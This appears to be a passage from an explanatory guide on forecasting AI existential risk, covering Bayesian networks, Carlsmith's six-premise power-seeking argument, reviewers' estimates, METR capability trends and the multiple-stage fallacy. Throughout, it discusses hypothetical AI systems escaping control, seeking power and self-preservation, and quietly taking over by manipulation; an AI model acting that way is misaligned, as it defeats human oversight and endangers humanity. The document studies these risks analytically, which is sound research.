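If security is weak, the chance that neither happens is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so the chance of at least one is 76%. The same calculation for strong security gives 19%, and the average of the two is 47.5%.

The network also works backwards from effects to causes. If the company discovers that spies have stolen the model, the probability that its security is weak rises from 50% to 86%. The probability that the model escapes then rises from 25% to 36%, even though the spies did nothing to help it. The network can also be used to estimate a policy's effect. Making the company's security strong would reduce the probability of losing control from 47.5% to 19%.

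In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow is a definite claim. Here, the lack of an arrow between theft and escape means that once someone knows how good the security is, they learn nothing more about escape from finding out about a theft. That could be wrong, because spies might have tampered with the model. In the forum discussion *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting*, a member of the MTAIR team said that one reason for not using a Bayesian network was that a mistaken independence assumption can force modellers to redo large parts of it. Another participant answered that a map with conditional probabilities would be a Bayesian network anyway. That seems right, since a model makes independence assumptions even when they are left unstated.

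Modellers can't avoid the problem by drawing every possible arrow, because a node with three true-or-false parents needs 8 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. The network also can't contain loops, so if fear of a rival makes a country build AI faster, and its speed frightens the rival, the network needs separate nodes for each country's position in each year.

### Extracting networks from text with language models

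Mapping one paper by hand can take hours. To save that time, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) introduces AMTAIR, a system that does the mapping with language models. The model first writes out the text's claims and the connections between them. A person can correct this map before the model assigns the probabilities each claim needs, using the author's numbers or, where there are none, the author's wording.

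To test how well human readers agree, Meyer asked two people experienced in formal logic to separately map the same paper, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, on how current and near-term AI could increase existential risk. Both readers found the same main dangers and causes. Their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decision-making. Such differences are unsurprising given wording such as AI "may intensify cyber warfare", to which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could assign any probability from 40% to 70%. According to *Appendix M* of the thesis, the readers' maps overlapped by roughly 85% on the main causal relationships, and their probabilities had a correlation of about 0.6.

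The evidence about AMTAIR itself is weaker. The appendix reports an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for recovering the structure of well-organised arguments. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses something or invents something. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 points of expert estimates in 70% of cases.

But Meyer writes in the main text that comprehensive validation "remains future work", and describes what tests would probably find. Meyer doesn't say in the appendix which texts produced the scores, and lists a proper set of test arguments among the things there was no time to build, so relying on the figures would be unwise. The arithmetic also needs checking, because the thesis's summary of Carlsmith's argument lists six probabilities whose product is 6.4% but gives the total as 5%.

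Meyer acknowledges that the system struggles with unstated assumptions, nested conditions, and words like "significant", which one author might use for 10% and another for 60%. It can also lose the connection between claims. If a passage argues that alignment is possible but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient, the system might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without linking them. The difficulty with unstated assumptions is a serious weakness, because Koçak and colleagues found that about three quarters of conclusions about AI on one podcast rested on at least one.

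People make similar mistakes. *Appendix M* includes two experts' maps of a short argument that advanced AI will probably seek resources and self-preservation, and that these drives could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One expert drew a chain from advanced AI through "unaligned instrumental goals" to catastrophe, which combines the drives and the lack of alignment into one claim. The other listed resource-seeking, self-preservation and alignment failure as separate contributors. Meyer considers both maps reasonable, but neither shows the drives and the lack of alignment as two linked premises. Anyone using the second map might conclude that fixing alignment would remove only one of three dangers, when according to the original argument it would make the drives safe.

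When someone maps a text by hand, it can also be unclear whether an arrow stands for a cause or a definition. *Appendix N*'s map of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper has an arrow from "AI helps regime monitor citizens" to "stable repressive regime". Monitoring could help cause such a regime, or it could be part of what "repressive" means. If it is part of the definition, no experiment could test the link.

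The two readers agreed on structure more than on numbers, and Meyer expects the same of experts in general. But the readers were describing another person's argument, not their own beliefs. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* instead says that experts on emerging technologies disagree "not just on probabilities but on fundamental causal mechanisms". The podcast study supports this, since causal claims were the largest group of root disagreements about extinction. When people disagree about what causes what, it's better to draw a separate map for each view than to average their numbers on a map that some of them reject.

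### Three tests for dependence

To test whether two claims are connected, a person can suppose that one is settled and see whether their estimate of the other changes. For example, learning that AI progress will certainly be gradual should raise their probability that developers can fix alignment problems by trial and error, because developers would have more chances to try. Learning that progress will be sudden should lower it. If neither would change the estimate, the claims are independent for that person.

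The test is whether learning that one claim is true should change the probability of another, even if neither causes the other. In the AI company example, theft doesn't cause escape, but news of a theft should still raise the probability of escape. Running the test in both directions helps because people often notice that a cause should change their view of its effect but forget that the effect is also evidence about the cause.

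A common cause can link several claims. In the map of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, compromised political decision-making makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate catastrophe all more likely, so these three risks should rise and fall together. Common causes are harder to spot when they aren't on the map. A reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram pointed out that it had no box for whether AI researchers will be cautious by default, which could affect many of the other boxes.

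A worked example shows how much this can matter. Take four claims: a leading developer skips serious safety tests, its security is weak, governments pass no binding rules, and nobody acts on warning signs. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each claim has a probability of 0.9 in a careless world and 0.1 in a careful one, and the claims are independent within each world.

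| | Careless world | Careful world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular claim is true | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All four are true | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| None is true | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.33 |

Someone who noticed only that each claim has a probability of 0.5 might multiply the four probabilities and get 0.06, but the correct answer is more than five times as large. Wrongly assuming independence can also make a risk look too big. If any one of the four failures were enough for a disaster, this assumption would give a 94% chance of at least one failure, when the true figure is 67%.

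This is because each claim is evidence about which world we are in. If the first claim is true, the probability of a careless world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second claim has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If all the earlier claims are true, the third has a probability of 0.89 and the fourth 0.90. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives 0.33 again.

A common cause that only weakly affects the claims may not be worth adding to the map. If the probabilities in the two worlds were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that all four claims hold would be 0.08, close to the 0.06 for independent claims.

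Two premises may seem to fit together only because they share a word, when the word means something different in each. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make this objection to the standard case for AI risk. They take the case to have two main premises. One is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The other is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips.

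Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about superintelligence needs *general intelligence*, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about and question one's goals. The orthogonality thesis needs *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. An AI with general intelligence might outwit humanity, but it could also decide that making paperclips is pointless. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might never question that goal, but the premise about losing control doesn't apply to it. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" means something different in each premise, and if it means the same thing in both, they argue, at least one premise is false. They still think that badly designed or badly used AI could do a great deal of damage.

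Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a 2021 reply. One answer to Müller and Cannon is that an AI can question a goal and still keep it. An ambitious person can understand every argument against ambition and stay ambitious. An AI wondering whether to stop caring about paperclips would presumably judge the idea by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. This answer keeps general intelligence in both premises, but it fails if thinking well enough about goals leads any mind towards good ones, as some moral philosophers believe.

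Another answer uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. Hacking, persuasion, military planning and weapons design are ways of achieving goals, so an AI far better than people at all of them could be dangerous even if it never questioned its goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that a mind unable to rethink its aims would also be bad at rethinking a failing plan. That is a separate claim about how minds work, and it should have its own place on the map. Their original objection is useful even to someone who rejects its conclusion, because it reveals the premise that skill at achieving goals is enough to overpower humanity.

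The same problem affects forecasts. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop on the MTAIR model where participants distinguished three kinds of advanced AI. Forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on the world, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by human-level performance on a wide range of tests. Carlsmith's argument is about a third kind, APS systems, which can plan, understand their strategic situation and match people at the tasks that matter for a takeover. Researchers disagree about which will come first, so using an AGI forecast in Carlsmith's argument could give the wrong date even if the forecast is accurate.

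### Do experts' beliefs come in bundles?

If experts tend to accept or reject several claims together, the claims may depend on one another, or the experts may have picked up their beliefs as a set. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. About 10% of those who received the survey by email responded.

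Field concludes that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who see a tool tend to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see an agent tend to believe that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

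The survey supports a looser conclusion, because Field identified the outlooks from correlations between pairs of answers and didn't run a statistical test for clusters. Many of the correlations are modest. The correlation between thinking AGI is too far away to worry about and thinking the risks are overstated was 0.33, so either answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite outlooks, so partial acceptance seems to be common among experts.

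Some of the correlation may come from mixing different groups. The few AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship, disagreed much more strongly than everyone else with the claims that risks are overstated and that people can always switch AI off. On the survey's averages, this gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between the two beliefs, even if they were unrelated within each group. Field's diagram of the outlooks shows only correlations of at least 0.25, so the mix of groups could explain a fair part of the correlation, but not all of it.

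Experts' views should cluster somewhat even if they reason well. An AI without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so anyone who accepts the claim about goals should be more confident about the off switch. Group loyalty would produce clustering even between claims that have no bearing on each other. One of Field's statements allows a partial check because it is about whether some AIs might have a welfare that people should care about, rather than whether AI is dangerous. Agreement with it was almost uncorrelated with thinking AGI is far away, but people who agreed were somewhat less likely to think the risks are overstated. This is only weak evidence that loyalty plays a part.

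Field also found that people who knew AI safety terms were less likely to hold the tool outlook. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people already worried about AI have more reason to read the research, and those who read it may also join a community that shares its conclusions. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

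A better test is to ask people how much each of their other beliefs would change if one claim proved true, then give them evidence about that claim and see which beliefs do change. Someone who learns that computer chips are getting cheaper more slowly than expected has a good reason to expect AGI later. If the same news makes them more confident that AI will never have goals, loyalty to a general outlook is a likely explanation.

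Field asked participants to read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and found no clear change in their views. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. The experts may have been loyal to their side, or they may have found the arguments weak or already familiar.

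Someone examining their own beliefs can write down the reason that connects two of them. Sometimes the only reason is that the same people believe both. That can still be evidence, because people who turn out to be right about one claim may be good judges of the other. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the two claims take the same kind of skill to judge. A group that correctly predicted the price of computer chips deserves some trust on when AGI will arrive, but very little on whether AGI will want to survive.

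## Putting conditional probabilities on the claims

When a conclusion needs several claims to be true together, the *chain rule* gives the probability that they all are. For three claims, it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The first term is the probability of A, the second is the probability of B given A, and the third is the probability of C given both A and B. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a friend posts a parcel today and, if she does, a 50% chance that it arrives tomorrow. Tomorrow is a Saturday, so if the parcel arrives, there is a 90% chance that somebody will be home to take it. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. Somebody is home on only 60% of days overall, but using that figure would give 24%, which is too low because somebody is more likely to be home on a Saturday.

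A *probability chain* is an estimate made this way. The rule is exact no matter how strongly the claims depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier claims.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known probability chain about AI comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns only the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power (such as science, hacking or military strategy), make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

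Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the number of futures, out of 1,000 imagined ones, in which every premise so far is true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Futures left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
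| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 135 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity, so the sixth premise is partly a value judgement. Someone who expects the AI systems to build a good world could reject that premise while accepting the other five.

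His reasons matter more than his figures because they show what would change each figure. He doubts the second premise because collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work without planning or strategic awareness. The third premise gets only 40% because it is a comparison. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a developer needs only one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and ordinary testing should expose many of the situations where it behaves badly. For the fourth, he expects smaller failures to give warning, but he also expects careless developers to press ahead and others to follow them. The fifth is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is much less severe than the end of human control.

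Carlsmith is unsure of the total. It is about 1% with his lowest plausible figures for the premises and about 40% with his highest, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines can't explain the whole revision. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the product to only 7.9% if the others stayed the same, and certainty about the second as well would have raised it to 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four premises, or have given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

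### How far informed readers differ

Twelve reviewers, among them philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own estimates. Ten of them answered in a form that fits the six premises:

| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major failure | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
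| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
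| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares regrouped the premises into three and arrived at a total above 77%. A second anonymous reviewer was almost sure that APS systems would be possible but put the total below 0.001%. Although all the reviewers had read the same report, the highest total was more than three million times the lowest.

The third premise, on alignment difficulty, accounts for more of this spread than any other. Because the figures are multiplied together, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, among the nine reviewers with a figure for every premise, differences over the third premise account for about 48% of the variation in the product, and differences over the fifth, whether humanity loses power, account for about 36%.

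Most of that comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and who doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Without him, the third and fifth premises tie at about 25% each. The first accounts for 20%, the fourth for 17%, the sixth for 11% and the second for 2%. With or without Thorstad, the reviewers disagree mainly about whether developers can make these systems safe and whether people could recover if they didn't, so most of the gap would remain even if the reviewers agreed on timelines.

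The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both have a total of 2%, but they disagree about almost every claim behind it. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be possible by 2070, but he is nearly certain that they will do enormous damage if they are possible and hard to align. The anonymous reviewer expects APS systems and expects alignment to be hard, but thinks warnings and corrections will almost always prevent a major failure. A funder who saw only the totals would miss that the two have reason to set different priorities. The anonymous reviewer has a strong reason to protect whatever makes those warnings and corrections work, such as incident reporting, while Wallace has more reason to find out whether AI is advancing faster than he thought.

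### When the early premises are settled

Suppose it becomes clear that APS systems are possible and that companies have strong incentives to build them. The simplest way to update a chain is to set the first two figures to 1 and leave the rest alone:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Carlsmith's 2021 figures then give about 10% instead of 5%. The reviewers' estimates change by very different amounts. Wallace's rises from 2% to 21%, because the premise he doubted most is now assumed true. The anonymous reviewer's rises only from 2% to 5%. Neel Nanda's, which reflected uncertainty about both premises, rises from 9% to 28%, while Thorstad's stays far below a thousandth of a percent. News about timelines should frighten people whose optimism depended on timelines, but others can reasonably remain almost unmoved.

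How close the first premise is to being settled depends on recent evidence about what AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. The tests measure a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon had doubled about every four months on METR's original tasks. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

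Models did worse on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America also reports that models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project went much further in the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would easily meet the first of the three APS conditions, which requires superiority only at some tasks that bring power. Lifland is the reviewer who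 gave the first premise 65%.

This forecast depends on METR's work more than it may appear to. Its biggest single source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons for the estimate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

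There is also evidence that progress in real work is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious objection to a forecast for 2027 but matters much less for 2070. A factor of 41 is between five and six doublings, so if real work is behind on the same four-month trend, the delay is a little under two years. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests a longer delay, but even at one doubling a year, real work would make up a factor of 41 in under six years.

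Errors in METR's measurements probably don't change this either. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10%.

65% now looks too low for the first premise as Carlsmith worded it. Keeping that estimate requires a reason to expect that progress will stall for decades, or that very able systems will lack planning or strategic awareness. Whether the premise will hold by 2028 is a separate question, and the answer is still very uncertain. The second premise is also better supported now, since companies are already building agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These agents are good evidence of an incentive to build systems that plan, but weaker evidence about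 strategic awareness, because a system can plan a software project without understanding what it would gain from power over people.

### Why the later figures need asking for again

The 10% above is correct only if the later figures stay the same, and they probably shouldn't. The 40% for the third premise was an average over all the ways the first two might come true, including APS systems in 2030 and APS systems in 2065. News that settles the first premise is also evidence about when the systems will arrive, who will build them and how, and each of these can affect how hard alignment will be. Carlsmith gave the time available, about fifty years, as a reason for hope about alignment.

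Suppose that in 2021 someone thought early and late arrival equally likely, and put the third premise at 60% if arrival was early and 20% if it was late. Their average for the premise was 40%. If they now learn that arrival will be early, they should use 60% instead. With the first two premises settled, this gives a total of 15%, rather than the 10% they would get from the old average.

New evidence can also lower a figure. Developers have had years of experience with systems that didn't exist in 2021. A reader who concludes from this that training removes most unwanted behaviour might put the third premise at 20%, which brings the total back to 5%. A reader who keeps the 40% is assuming that the evidence in each direction cancels out.

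The fifth premise has the same problem. Carlsmith thought that people would have less time to notice and correct failures if AI development itself became increasingly automated. Lifland and colleagues rely on that automation for their forecast, so anyone who accepts their evidence on the first premise has some reason to raise the probability of the fifth too.

Wallace's 30% for the third premise may also be out of date. He suspected that nobody could build APS systems without first understanding AI goals fairly well, and that this understanding would help with alignment. That reason would no longer hold if companies produced APS systems by training alone, with nobody able to read their goals. Nobody can work out his new figure from the old one, so someone would have to ask him for it.

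### Getting usable numbers from people

Small changes in wording can change the answers substantially. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey that asked experts how likely machines were to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Their median probability was more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was put. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, their medians were 3% or 10%, even though the two events are nearly the same. Whoever asks should therefore include the full definition with the question and check that the respondent is using it.

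Plainer wording can introduce a different error. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the third premise as the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that are misaligned with human goals. This is much easier to understand but drops the comparison between safe and unsafe systems. Someone could reasonably give this version 90% and the original 40%. The review states that its claims are not identical to the originals, so a probability for one version doesn't belong in a chain built from the other.

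Every forecast needs a deadline and a record of the date it was given. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in November, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The question also needs to state its conditions. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so someone who expects governments to impose one can't simply copy it.

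It is best to ask for the overall probability first, before the respondent has a product to match it to, and then to ask about the premises in the order the events would happen. Before answering each question, the respondent should imagine that the earlier premises have come true and consider how that probably happened. If the product of the premise probabilities differs from the overall probability, the gap is worth discussing. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was wary of long chains of premises, which is an objection to the method itself. A gap can also arise because the respondent has in mind a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

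Asking the same question in a different form can expose inconsistencies. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and versions that asked for the probability of avoiding each step. The three-premise version comes to 4.6% and the six-premise version to 5.1%. The three-premise figure should be the higher one, because that version doesn't require strong incentives and so covers every future that the six-premise version does, plus some others. Both figures round to 5%, but the same check would catch a large mistake. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six premises.

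Finally, respondents should give a range as well as a best guess, and say what the range means. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, so whether the forecast comes true may depend on which set of tasks counts. Respondents should name a specific measure, because a forecast of only "rapid progress" could not be proved wrong, and they should say how the forecast will be judged if the measure changes.

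Combining the probability ranges for separate premises takes care. Multiplying all the low ends together, or all the high ends, assumes that a person's best estimates were wrong in the same direction on every premise. Carlsmith got his range of 1% to 40% this way. Drawing each figure at random from its own range gives a narrower spread but, as he notes, misses some of the correlations between premises.

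## How multiplying probabilities goes wrong and how to check it

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication in a probability chain is valid, but the answer can still be badly wrong if people put in the wrong numbers or if the outcome can come about in ways the chain leaves out. Critics of probability chains say that both errors usually make the total too low, and that adding stages makes the underestimate worse.

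### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Some months later Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with 25% on Silver's figures. Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets a total that is far too small. He blames three habits for this error.

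One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 in the later contests, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won several. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than living through one.

Another is avoiding probabilities near 1. The markets' 74% implies something like 90% for one of the two remaining stages and 80% for the other. Without the markets, those figures would have sounded overconfident. But a long chain needs figures like that to reach a high total:

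| Probability of each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

If an event is 90% likely and someone splits it into ten equally likely stages, they have to give each stage about 99% to get the right answer. Someone too cautious to go higher than 90% per stage gets an overall probability of 35%, and someone who stops at 80% gets 11%. A sceptic who wants a low overall probability can get one by listing more stages.

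The remaining habit is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could come about by another route. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He pointed out that trying to look reasonably uncertain about every premise pushes the answer towards 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. When Soares tested himself, his quick figures came to 77% for a three-premise version but only 69% for all six premises, even though he had just warned about this effect.

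Carlsmith's own three-premise total was no higher than his six-premise one, which counts slightly against Soares's suspicion.

### The case for splitting anyway

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business if society did not collapse. He had also looked for other routes to revival and thought them all much less likely than the main one. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

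Kaufman conceded part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine several surprises and absorb what they would mean, which makes such estimates less trustworthy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example of this difficulty, reading Kaufman as giving only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve nearly all the later odds too. Kaufman would have had to work this through for about thirty separate probabilities.

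Kaufman still recommends the method. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. Another participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used such chains all the time. But a business can measure how many people click a button, and tournament forecasters soon learn whether they were right. People estimating the chance of an AI takeover have no past cases to check their figures against. Yudkowsky gave two examples, one of them Kaufman's, but neither side has systematic evidence on how chains perform without that feedback.

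Carlsmith defends his approach in his replies to Soares by arguing that some claims require many things to happen. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judges this as a single claim will miss how unlikely it is. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to split an argument into exactly as many parts as it has. He sees at least three in the case for AI catastrophe by 2070: somebody builds the AI, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve that problem and die as a result. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for largely separate reasons.

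When one factor affects several stages, Carlsmith suggests making it a separate premise. In Silver's case, the factor might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Suppose the chance of this was 10%, and that an effective campaigner passes each stage with probability 0.9 and an ineffective one with probability 0.45. The chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%, which matches Silver's estimate. But the chance of passing all six is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or 6%, about four times what Silver's method gives. The hidden factor plays the same role as the careless world in the earlier example of four safety failures. It's also easier to ask someone how likely it is that Trump was an effective campaigner than to ask for six conditional probabilities that each account for it correctly.

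### Other routes, and the opposite error

A chain gives the probability that its outcome happens by the listed route. To get the full probability, one has to add the chance that it happens some other way:

P(outcome) = P(all premises true and outcome) + P(some premise false) × P(outcome given that some premise is false)

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance that at least one premise is false. If one in twenty of those cases still ended in catastrophe, the total risk would rise by 4.75 percentage points, nearly doubling.

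Soares and Carlsmith discussed examples of such futures. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. People might also get alignment wrong even if it was easy. Carlsmith doubted that routes like these made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, because nearly any story of an AI takeover would satisfy most of his premises. Participants in a workshop on *A model based approach to AI existential risk* were less comfortable with the premise about a trillion dollars of damage. It seemed to fit poorly with a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure, which might do little visible damage until it was complete.

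Counting routes can also make an outcome look too likely. Suppose someone lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With twenty routes it would be 88%. But if the ten routes all depend on the same thing, such as an AI that is both hostile and able to overpower everyone, they may all happen in the same futures, which would make the total 10%. If no two could happen together, the total would be 100%. The ten figures alone are compatible with any total from 10% to 100%, so we can learn little from a long list of dangers until we work out how much they overlap.

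People's reluctance to use extreme probabilities also causes errors here. Someone who gives every obscure danger at least a 1% chance can reach a high total just by thinking of more dangers.

### Does disaster or survival need many things to go right?

Carlsmith's chain treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires several conditions to all hold. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires this, and he offered a chain for it. In his chain, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture is competent and takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that either outcome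 tends to look unlikely when it is the one that has to meet all the conditions.

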